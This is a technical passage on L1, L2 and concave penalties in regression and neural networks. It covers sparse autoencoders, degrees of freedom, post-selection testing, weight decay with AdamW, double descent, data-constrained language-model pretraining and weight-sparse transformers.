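In a linear model, a concave penalty can remove the convexity that makes the lasso easy to solve. This matters less in a network, whose objective is already non-convex. MCP also has a finite slope at zero, unlike the 2/3-power penalty that comes from writing each weight as a product of three factors, so a weight near zero can grow under MCP whenever it could grow under a lasso.

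Luo and Halabi tested the penalties on 200 simulated data sets per setting, with independent Gaussian inputs and four relevant ones:

f(x) = log(|x₁| + 0.1) + x₁x₂ + x₂ + exp(x₃ + x₄)

The response was f(x) plus noise, a yes-or-no label whose probability depended on f(x), or a survival time. The table shows results for 500 samples and 1,000 inputs. Each entry is the average number of inputs kept, followed by the share of the four relevant inputs missed. STG is an existing method that multiplies each input by a random gate and penalises the expected number of open gates.

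| Method | Regression | Classification | Survival, all times observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | 245.0; 29.2% | 165.4; 21.5% | 184.8; 20.0% |
| STG | 19.2; 12.1% | 40.9; 15.6% | – |
| Group MCP | 4.1; 5.8% | 6.5; 16.2% | 4.1; 1.5% |
| Group SCAD | 4.1; 7.1% | 6.8; 16.8% | 4.1; 1.6% |

The networks with concave penalties predicted about as well as a network given only the four relevant inputs, while the group lasso network overfitted. In the regression test, the group lasso kept an average of 17.7 of the 20 inputs with 300 samples and 19.3 with 500, so more data did not improve its selection.

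Shrinkage explains why the group lasso keeps extra inputs, but it does not easily explain why a model with 245 inputs misses more than a quarter of the relevant ones. Training may be part of the reason. Like LassoNet, these methods start from a dense network and remove inputs as λ rises, and a dense network with 1,000 inputs can fit the noise in 500 responses. Luo and Halabi kept the first round of training short to limit this overfitting. They also chose λ by prediction error on held-out data, which favours a small λ for any penalty that shrinks large weights.

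The difference mattered less for prediction in a trial of 631 men with prostate cancer, with 635 clinical and genetic variables as inputs. Over 100 random splits of the patients, the three penalised networks predicted survival about equally well, but those with concave penalties selected fewer variables. Nobody knows which of these variables truly matter, and Luo and Halabi do not prove that their method selects the right ones.

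### Refitting without the penalty

An analyst can also use the lasso only to select inputs, then refit the model on those inputs without a penalty. In the earlier example, where soft thresholding turned coefficients of 3 and 0.4 into 2.5 and 0, refitting gives 3 and 0.

Refitting changes which λ works best. In the earlier example of 100 orthonormal inputs, 10 of them with very large coefficients, the lasso's total squared error at λ = 3.3 standard errors is 119, and refitting reduces it to 11. At λ = 1.14, the best value for prediction without refitting, refitting raises the error from 33 to 76, because the model includes about 23 irrelevant inputs and refitting restores the noise in their coefficients that the penalty had suppressed. An analyst who plans to refit should therefore choose λ by the error of the refitted model.

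### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders provide a case in modern AI where the lasso's shrinkage formula applies almost directly. A language model represents each piece of text by vectors of numbers, called activations, inside its layers. Researchers who try to interpret these vectors often assume that each is approximately a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, with each direction standing for some concept. A sparse autoencoder learns such a set of directions d₁, …, d_M and writes an activation vector x as

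x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where b is a constant vector and the strengths fᵢ are mostly zero. A single ReLU layer, the encoder, computes the strengths from x. In the original design, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the strengths.

With the directions fixed, finding the best strengths for one vector x is a lasso problem with non-negative coefficients, where the entries of x are the responses and the directions are the input variables. The encoder only approximates the solution because it must compute the strengths in one pass. Rescaling is a problem here too, since halving the strengths and doubling the directions would halve the penalty. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

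If only one direction is present, with true strength g, the best estimate a minimises (g − a)² + λa. The solution is a = g − λ/2, or zero if g is smaller than λ/2. With g = 1 and λ = 1, the autoencoder's estimate is one half.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured this effect in Pythia-70m, a small language model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 directions on each of the model's six layers. The formula predicts that their penalty makes every strength 0.51 too low. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original vectors, and in the last layer they were 99.5% as long.

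These ratios overstate the bias somewhat. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than the original on average, even when it has no shrinkage bias. They propose measuring the rescaling factor that minimises the reconstruction error.

Wright and Sharkey's remedy was the equivalent of refitting after the lasso. They froze the encoder, so the same directions stayed active, then retrained the directions, and a scaling factor for each, without the penalty. This reduced the squared error by 9%. It also removed 24% of the increase in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text) caused by using the reconstructions in the model. Retraining the encoder without the penalty destroyed much of the sparsity.

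The simple formula also predicts that shrinkage does not depend on how often a direction is active, but in the experiment, directions that were active more often gained more strength from retraining. The formula assumes that directions do not interfere with one another, which is unrealistic when 2,048 directions share 512 dimensions.

Gated sparse autoencoders use one calculation to select the active directions and another to estimate their strengths, whereas the original encoder combines these tasks. The L1 penalty applies only to the first calculation. In tests on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found almost no remaining shrinkage, and the gated version needed about half as many active directions for a comparable reconstruction.

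Correcting the strengths accounted for only a small part of this improvement. The researchers took an ordinary L1-trained autoencoder, froze its directions and learned new scales and offsets for the strengths. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the gated version, because the L1 penalty had also made the autoencoder learn worse directions.

Other designs removed the L1 penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gave each direction a learned threshold and used a JumpReLU function, which sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Its penalty counts the active directions instead of adding up their strengths. The slope of this count is zero almost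 everywhere, so training uses the values near each threshold to estimate how a small shift in the threshold would change the average error and the average count.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured shrinkage in a toy model that compressed 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal took an L1 and a TopK autoencoder, each with about four active directions per vector, fixed which directions were active and re-optimised their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5% on average in the L1 autoencoder and barely changed in the TopK one. Reconstruction error fell by 91% for L1 and 65% for TopK. Since the TopK error fell with almost no shrinkage to correct, shrinkage probably accounts for only part of the 91%.

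An autoencoder can fail to detect features even without shrinkage. In Bal's best TopK autoencoder, a learned direction lay close to each of the 22 features, but for two of them the matching direction never activated when the feature was present. In each case, the toy model had placed two features in opposite directions, and the autoencoder used one direction for both. Because a direction's strength cannot be negative, it responded to only one of the two features.

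In 2025 and 2026, the L1 penalty was mainly a baseline for sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's open collection for its Gemma 3 models, which uses JumpReLU with a penalty on the squared difference between the number of active directions and a target, with targets ranging from 10 to 150. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists JumpReLU autoencoders for Llama 3.1 as well. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which selects the largest strengths across a whole batch of vectors, as the state of the art and finds that they perform almost identically. L1 penalties still appear in comparisons, such as the standard and gated versions in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

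How much each remedy contributes is less clear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that gated training and end-to-end training, which also takes the language model's output into account, each roughly halved the number of active directions compared with an L1 baseline. No study has compared the two under matched conditions or tested them together.

### Degrees of freedom

Shrinkage also has a benefit, which becomes visible when one measures how closely a model follows the noise in its training data. Suppose that the laboratory could repeat its experiment with the same patients and the same gene measurements but new noise in the responses. The degrees of freedom of a fitting method are

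df = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

where ŷᵢ is the fitted response for patient i and the covariance is taken over the repeated experiments. The more the fitted values follow the noise, the larger this number. It also determines how much the training error flatters the model. On average, the squared error on new responses from the same patients exceeds the training error by 2σ²·df/n.

Least squares on 10 genes chosen in advance has 10 degrees of freedom, so with 300 patients and σ = 1, its training error is too low by 0.067 on average. *On the "Degrees of Freedom" of the Lasso* (Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2007) proves that the lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero coefficients, assuming Gaussian noise, a fixed λ and inputs that are not redundant. A lasso that keeps 10 genes on average therefore fits the noise no more than least squares on 10 genes chosen in advance, although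 it selects them from 1,000.

Searching for inputs adds degrees of freedom, but shrinkage offsets the increase exactly. The table compares three rules that keep the same inputs, using an example with 100 irrelevant orthonormal inputs and a cut-off of two standard errors.

| Rule | Inputs kept on average | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| MCP with a = 3 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Lasso, then refitting | 4.6 | 26.1 |

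An irrelevant input passes the cut-off of 2 standard errors only because of noise. If z is its least-squares coefficient in standard errors, its contribution to the degrees of freedom after refitting is the average of z² among the inputs that pass, which is 5.7. The lasso subtracts 2 from the size of z, so the contribution becomes the average of |z|(|z| − 2), which is exactly 1. A lasso coefficient grows gradually from zero as |z| passes the cut-off, whereas a refitted coefficient jumps from 0 to 2 standard errors in size. A small change in the noise can trigger that jump, so refitting makes the predictions more sensitive to noise.

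Concave penalties and refitting reduce bias but make estimates more sensitive to noise. This trade-off is worthwhile when the relevant effects are strong and the cut-off excludes nearly all the irrelevant inputs. When many weak effects lie near the cut-off, the lasso's shrinkage can be an advantage.

The number of non-zero weights in a network does not generally equal its degrees of freedom. The function f(x) = uwx has two weights, but least squares can fit only the slope uw, so it has one degree of freedom. Counting active neurons instead would ignore that training also adjusts their incoming weights. A diagonal network with weight decay is an exception because its global minimiser is the lasso solution, so its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero weight products.

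For other networks, one can estimate degrees of freedom by changing the responses slightly, retraining and recording how much the fitted values change. Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a simulation method for classifiers with sigmoid activations. They found that the networks had far fewer degrees of freedom than parameters, with a difference of several orders of magnitude on some real data sets. Deeper networks had fewer degrees of freedom than shallower ones with the same number of parameters.

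A network can have far fewer degrees of freedom than parameters without being strongly regularised. A regression network that reproduces all 300 training responses, including their noise, has ŷᵢ = yᵢ and therefore exactly 300 degrees of freedom, whether it has 500 parameters or 50,101.

### Why ordinary p-values fail after selection

A p-value is the probability that an input with no effect would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. The usual calculation assumes that the analyst chose the input before looking at the data. If the lasso selected the input because it matched the responses well, the calculation reuses that match as evidence of an effect.

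Suppose that none of the 1,000 genes affects the response and that the genes are independent. As λ falls, the lasso first selects the gene most strongly correlated with the response. An ordinary test of that gene on the same patients typically gives a p-value of about 0.0007, and the p-value is almost certain to be below 0.05. A valid test would give a p-value below 0.05 only 5% of the time.

For linear models, statisticians developed the debiased lasso, which tests every input instead of only the selected ones. It corrects each coefficient by

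b̂ⱼ = β̂ⱼ + zⱼ·(y − Xβ̂) / (zⱼ·xⱼ)

where zⱼ is the part of gene j's measurements that a second lasso cannot predict from the other genes. The correction estimates how much of gene j's effect remains in the residuals. In the orthonormal example, it turns the lasso's coefficients of 2.5 and 0 back into 3 and 0.4. Under suitable conditions, b̂ⱼ has an approximately normal distribution around the true coefficient, which gives valid p-values and confidence intervals.

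The standard theory requires the number of relevant inputs to be small compared with √n/log(p). For 300 patients and 1,000 genes, this quantity is about 2.5, so the theory offers little assurance if 10 genes are relevant. The method also has no direct equivalent for a network, because a network has no single coefficient for gene j.

### Testing an input on held-out data

A network's predictions are still testable. One can ask whether it predicts new patients better with gene j than without it. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to test the inputs that their gated network selects:

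1. Split the patients into a training set and a test set.
2. Select inputs with the training set, then train one network on all the selected inputs and another on all of them except j.
3. Calculate both networks' errors on the test set, and subtract the average squared error of the network without j from that of the network with j.
4. Pool the errors of the two networks, divide them at random into two equal groups and recalculate the difference. Repeat this many times.
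5. Take as the p-value the share of random divisions that give a lower difference than the real one.

Selection cannot bias the test set, because the test patients played no part in it. In simulations with 1,000 samples and an irrelevant input, the significance test wrongly found an effect in 1% of 500 data sets after selection, which is lower than necessary for a test at the usual 5% level. Without selection, when the networks used all the other inputs, the rate was 13%, which is too high.

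Training noise may explain the 13%. The test compares two particular trained networks, and one can be more accurate than the other by chance, even if input j is irrelevant. These chance differences are probably larger when the networks have many irrelevant inputs to overfit.

The random divisions in step 4 help explain the 1%. Both networks' errors for a patient contain the same noise, which largely cancels in the real comparison. Dividing the pooled errors at random breaks up these pairs, so the noise no longer cancels and the random differences vary much more than the real one does. This makes false alarms rarer but weak effects harder to detect. With 150 test patients and Gaussian noise, an input must reduce the squared error by about 0.27σ² to reach the 5% level. Randomly swapping the two errors within each patient would preserve the pairs and should detect smaller effects.

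Splitting the data also makes selection harder. If the laboratory uses half of its 300 patients for selection, those 150 barely meet Wainwright's threshold of about 149 for finding 10 relevant genes with a linear lasso. An analyst who tests many selected genes must also correct for the number of tests, since testing 20 irrelevant genes at the 5% level would produce one false finding on average.

Even when its p-value is valid, this test shows only whether gene j improves the predictions beyond what the other selected genes provide. In Zhao and Yu's three-input example, x₃ is irrelevant once a model contains both x₁ and x₂. If selection missed x₁, x₃ would improve the predictions by serving as a proxy for x₁, and the test could correctly detect that improvement even though x₃ has no effect of its own.

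## L1 and L2 penalties in large networks

Engineers usually train large image classifiers and language models with weight decay rather than an L1 penalty. Weight decay does not necessarily limit what such a network can fit. Its effect depends on its strength, how often training repeats the data, and whether rescaling the weights changes the network's output.

### Fitting random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* gave every training image a random label and trained standard networks without changing their settings. Without weight decay, every network fitted the random labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with at least 99% accuracy. Accuracy on test images was about 10%, the same as guessing among the ten classes. With weight decay, an Inception network and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, but AlexNet did not.

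Weight decay made little difference when the networks were trained on the true labels. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images).

| Network | With weight decay | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Inception without normalisation | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet | 77.4% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 53.4% | 52.4% |
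| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.4% | 50.5% |

The effect was larger on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. With no other regularisation, weight decay raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%. It also lowered training accuracy on random labels from 95.2% to 87.8%, so it reduced memorisation but did not prevent it. Data augmentation alone raised test accuracy to 73.0%. The paper concludes that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap between training and test error.

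The experiment rules out explanations based only on the architecture, training method and λ. These are the same for true and random labels, so any complexity measure that depends only on them gives both networks the same value, although one predicts well and the other does no better than chance. Rademacher complexity also gives no useful bound here, because it is close to its maximum for any class that can fit almost all labellings. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) states the argument in reverse: if the effective class of functions were simple, the networks would have had a high training error on random labels.

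However, the experiment does not rule out explanations based on the size of the fitted weights. A fixed λ does not cap the weights, which can grow if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty. In the earlier ridge example with λ = 0.5, a least-squares coefficient of 3 shrinks to 1.5, and one of 30 shrinks to 15. A network may likewise need much larger weights to fit random labels than true ones, and a bound that uses the fitted weights could then be larger for the random labels. As discussed earlier, most bounds of this kind are too loose to be informative for deep networks.

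### Double descent

Double descent provides a stronger case for the L2 penalty. As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak when the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. The error can also peak as the number of training samples grows. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) asked in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* whether a well-chosen L2 penalty removes these peaks.

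They proved that it does in linear regression with independent standard Gaussian inputs. If λ multiplies the sum of squared coefficients and the errors are summed rather than averaged, the best value is λ = pσ²/‖β*‖², whatever the number of samples. The expected error, not counting the noise in new responses, is then the average of

Σᵢ σ²/(γᵢ² + λ)

where the γᵢ are the singular values of the data matrix, which measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. An extra sample cannot lower any singular value, so it cannot raise the expected error. Without a penalty, and with at least as many samples as inputs, the corresponding sum is Σᵢ σ²/γᵢ². When the two numbers are close, some singular values are almost zero and the sum becomes very large.

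The next table applies standard formulas to one of their examples, with 500 inputs, σ = 0.5 and true coefficients of total length 1. The best λ is 125.

| Samples | Expected error without a penalty | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 490 | 13.6 | 0.40 |
| 510 | 13.9 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that, among models that use a random projection of the inputs, larger ones are never worse under the best λ. But the result does not hold for all data. In an example they constructed with two inputs, one much noisier than the other, adding a second sample raises the expected error from 8.16 to 8.18, because the same λ applies to both inputs and the noisy one requires a much stronger penalty.

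For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Nakkiran and colleagues trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With little or no weight decay, the test error showed a clear peak as width increased, but it fell almost steadily when λ was tuned for each width. No single λ was best for every width, so an engineer who enlarges a network without retuning the weight decay may see a peak that tuning would remove.

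### When the size of the weights does not matter

Many modern networks contain normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, for example, takes a neuron's weighted input for each example in a batch, subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 10, 20 and 30. Multiplying all the weights into the neuron by 10 therefore leaves its normalised values unchanged.

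If multiplying all of a network's weights w by any positive constant leaves its predictions unchanged, shrinking the weights can bring an L1 or L2 penalty arbitrarily close to zero. The penalised error then has no global minimiser, as with the first-layer penalty that rescaling can shrink, so the theorems about minimisers do not apply.

Weight decay still affects training, because it changes how far each step turns the weight vector w. Let r be the length of w, G the length of the error's gradient when w is rescaled to length 1, η the learning rate, and (λ/2)‖w‖² the penalty.

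1. Since the error is the same at w and at w/r, its slope at w has length G/r. Larger weights have smaller slopes.
2. The slope is perpendicular to w, because lengthening w does not change the error. A training step therefore moves the weights sideways by ηG/r and turns them by an angle of about ηG/r². The effective learning rate is η/r².
3. By Pythagoras, each step adds η²G²/r² to r². Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling.
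4. Weight decay subtracts about 2ηλr² from r² at each step. The two changes balance when r² = G√(η/(2λ)), and each step then turns the weights by √(2ηλ).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians per step. Quadrupling either λ or η doubles it, so in such a network λ is in effect a second setting for the learning rate.

Real networks usually have some weights whose size does matter, such as those of the output layer. Weight decay can still act as a penalty on these weights.

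### AdamW

Most language models train with AdamW, whose weight decay is not the slope of a fixed L2 penalty. AdamW is a version of Adam, which divides the average recent slope m for each weight by that weight's typical slope size √v. If the objective contains an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's slope by √v as well. AdamW instead applies the decay separately:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/√v

Suppose two weights both equal 1 and have typical gradient magnitudes of 1 and 0.01. With λ = 0.001 and learning rate η, an L2 penalty under Adam shrinks the first by about 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η. AdamW shrinks both by 0.001η.

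When weight decay balances the error gradient, the average gradient is −λ√v·w under AdamW and −λw under an L2 penalty. Because √v depends on the course of training, AdamW does not minimise the error plus any penalty fixed in advance.

AdamW can undo the sparsity that weight decay produces when a model multiplies two weights u and w. That sparsity depends on the data loss having a gradient for u that is proportional to w. AdamW divides this gradient by √v, which is also proportional to w, so the dependence on w cancels. In the earlier example with least-squares coefficients of 3 and 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the ordinary L2 penalty on u and w gives coefficients of 2.5 and 0. If noise from random batches keeps the typical size of the remaining error at 1, AdamW's balance condition is z − uw = 0.5|u|, with u and w of equal size. This gives nonzero coefficients of 2.25 and 0.18. The calculation covers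 a single pair of weights, so it does not show how much sparsity AdamW removes in a full network.

### Weight decay as a training aid

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether weight decay helps because of the penalised objective or because of how it affects training. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 with large and small initial learning rates, then finished every run at the same small rate. Runs with the same penalty strength λ ended with the same training error and weight norm, so they had minimised the L2 objective equally well. But their test errors differed, and the large initial rate gave the lowest.

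On Tiny ImageNet, test error depended mainly on the product ηλ and was lowest when this was about 0.005. The same product determines the turning angle derived above, but test error also depended on it in networks whose weights cannot be rescaled freely. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that weight decay stops the weights from growing large enough for the training error to vanish, so random batches continue to add noise to the training steps. They conjecture that this noise steers training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. In their measurements, sensitivity fell steadily as ηλ rose, but test error fell and then rose again, so lower sensitivity did not always mean lower test error.

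A GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters, trained on web text with almost no repetition, had nearly the same error on new text as on its training text even without weight decay, so there was almost no overfitting to prevent. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training error. A limit on capacity would not do this, since it can only make the training data harder to fit.

D'Angelo and colleagues then removed the weight decay and adjusted the learning rate so that η/‖w‖ matched its value in the runs with decay. This ratio is the effective learning rate for optimisers like Adam, whose steps do not depend on the scale of the gradient. The adjusted run reproduced the whole training curve. Weight decay had a separate benefit in low-precision arithmetic. At a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without it became unstable and never recovered, while training in full precision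 stayed stable.

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* concludes that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". The evidence from language models doesn't support so broad a claim, because a model that sees each text about once has little chance to overfit. Training repeatedly on a small data set is a better test of whether weight decay controls complexity.

### Repeating scarce text

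Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, ran this test with 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They trained four sizes of language model with AdamW and tuned the weight decay, which is usually 0.1 for language models, together with the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They searched within preset limits until the error on new text no longer fell when they doubled or halved the weight decay or the number of passes, or moved the learning rate one step up or down.

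| Parameters | Best weight decay | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With weight decay fixed at 0.1, the largest model predicted worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even with the best learning rate and number of passes. With tuned weight decay, every increase in size improved prediction, as Nakkiran and colleagues had found for image classifiers. Extrapolating a curve fitted to the four tuned models gives a loss that approaches 3.43 (a perplexity of about 31) as the model grows, compared with a best loss of about 3.75 (a perplexity of about 43) at the usual setting. The largest tuned model did as well as the usual recipe would with an estimated 2.1 times as much data.

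The best weight decay rose with the number of parameters and fell with the number of tokens. It stayed near 0.8 when both grew in proportion. Models did not improve steadily with size when all of them used 0.8, the best value for the smallest model.

A weight decay of 0.1 has so little effect in these runs because it shrinks the weights too slowly. At the peak learning rate of 0.001, it removes 0.01% of each weight per step, so the contribution of an early update takes about 10,000 steps to shrink by 63%. The largest model trained for only about 6,100 steps. With a weight decay of 3.2, the same shrinkage takes about 310 steps at that learning rate.

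Later experiments confirm that strong weight decay helps when training data is repeated. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Strong weight decay, tuned together with the learning rate and the number of passes, lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Without further tuning, the same weight decay lowered the loss from 3.60 to 3.48 in a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in randomly masked words. Training the ordinary models on masked text as well as the original lowered the loss by at most about 0.03 more, a much smaller improvement than weight decay gave.

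Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, separated overfitting from the other causes of error. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and described the loss by

E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and R the number of extra passes over them. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The last term measures overfitting, and raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. Cutting the number of parameters by 70% would reduce this term by the same amount, but it would also increase the term A/N^α, which measures the cost of a model that is too small. In this sense, weight decay lowers effective capacity without removing parameters.

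When the model sees each text only once, there is no overfitting to reduce, and a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every computing budget. With 250 million tokens, the formula predicts that 1.0 becomes better above about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, when repetition is common. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best configuration that Lovelace and colleagues predicted for each setting had a perplexity of 20.3 with a weight decay of 1.0 and 23.1 with 0.1. They used the same learning rate for both, so a change in the effective learning rate may explain part of the difference.

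*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that, even with plentiful text, the best weight decay was between 0.5 and 1.0 for models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. A best value above 0.1 is therefore not in itself a sign that weight decay is preventing overfitting. The evidence that weight decay controls complexity is that the best value rises as data become scarcer relative to the model, and that strong decay reduces the harm from repeating training data.

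Other sources of regularisation can partly replace weight decay. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models on 1 billion tokens and also tuned the batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, batches of 64 text sequences gave a loss of 2.977, compared with 3.124 for batches of 512. With the smaller batches, the best weight decay was 0.3 from the first pass to the twentieth. Tuning weight decay mattered more for large batches and scarcer data. Small batches add noise to training, which probably limits overfitting, so less weight decay is needed.

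Min also reshuffled the text between passes, while Kim and colleagues used a fifth as much text, in batches of 64 and in a fixed order. These differences may explain why Kim and colleagues needed much stronger decay. They also found no benefit from weight decay when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. The experiments show that weight decay can reduce overfitting in large networks, but not whether it does so by keeping the weights small or by changing the path they take during training.

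### L1 penalties and pruning

Neither normalisation nor AdamW sets many weights to exactly zero, so making a network sparse requires another method, such as an L1 penalty or magnitude pruning. Magnitude pruning removes small weights on the assumption that they are unimportant, and does not shrink the weights it keeps.

The rescaling symmetry can make this assumption fail. In the two-neuron ReLU network used earlier, every weight is at least 1 in size. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes the neuron's output weight 0.3, the smallest weight in the network. Removing that weight disconnects the neuron and changes the prediction at (2, 0) from 16 to 1. Weight decay reduces this problem because it favours neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights have equal length.

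In the earlier comparison by Kolb and colleagues, the two-factor version of the L1 penalty clearly beat magnitude pruning on CIFAR-10 but only matched it on Tiny ImageNet. Those networks are far smaller than current language models, so the results do not show which method works better in models of that size.

An L1 penalty can also apply to the outputs of hidden neurons, called activations, instead of the weights. Each text then activates only a few neurons, but different texts can activate different ones, so the network may still need all its weights. Rescaling can lower this penalty too, by shrinking the activations and enlarging the outgoing weights to compensate. A language model trained with the penalty would therefore need a limit on those weights, like the fixed length of each direction in a sparse autoencoder.

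### Weight-sparse language models

Recent work on sparse language models avoids the shrinkage bias of an L1 penalty by fixing the number of non-zero weights directly, as iterative hard thresholding does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) aimed to make a model's workings easier to understand. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could perform the task with everything else removed. The circuits in sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text. Sparser weights also led to sparser activations.

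The small circuits were sufficient for their tasks by construction. To test whether they were also necessary, the researchers removed only the circuit from the model, and performance on the task dropped sharply.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in two sparse models, one trained on computer code and the other on simple stories. A substantial share of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. This makes it less likely that the surviving weights are an arbitrary selection that happens to work.

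None of these tests shows support recovery, meaning that the surviving weights are the right ones. Suppose two genes have identical measurements and a sparse model uses only the first. The weight on that gene is sufficient for the prediction, removing it ruins the prediction, and it has a clear interpretation. But a model that used the second gene would pass the same tests. Language models can compute the same output in many more ways, and nobody knows a true set of weights to compare them with. Researchers could train several sparse models from different starting weights and check whether the same circuits appear, after allowing for reordering and rescaling. Agreement would show that the circuits are reproducible, though training could still favour the same one of several equally good solutions every time.
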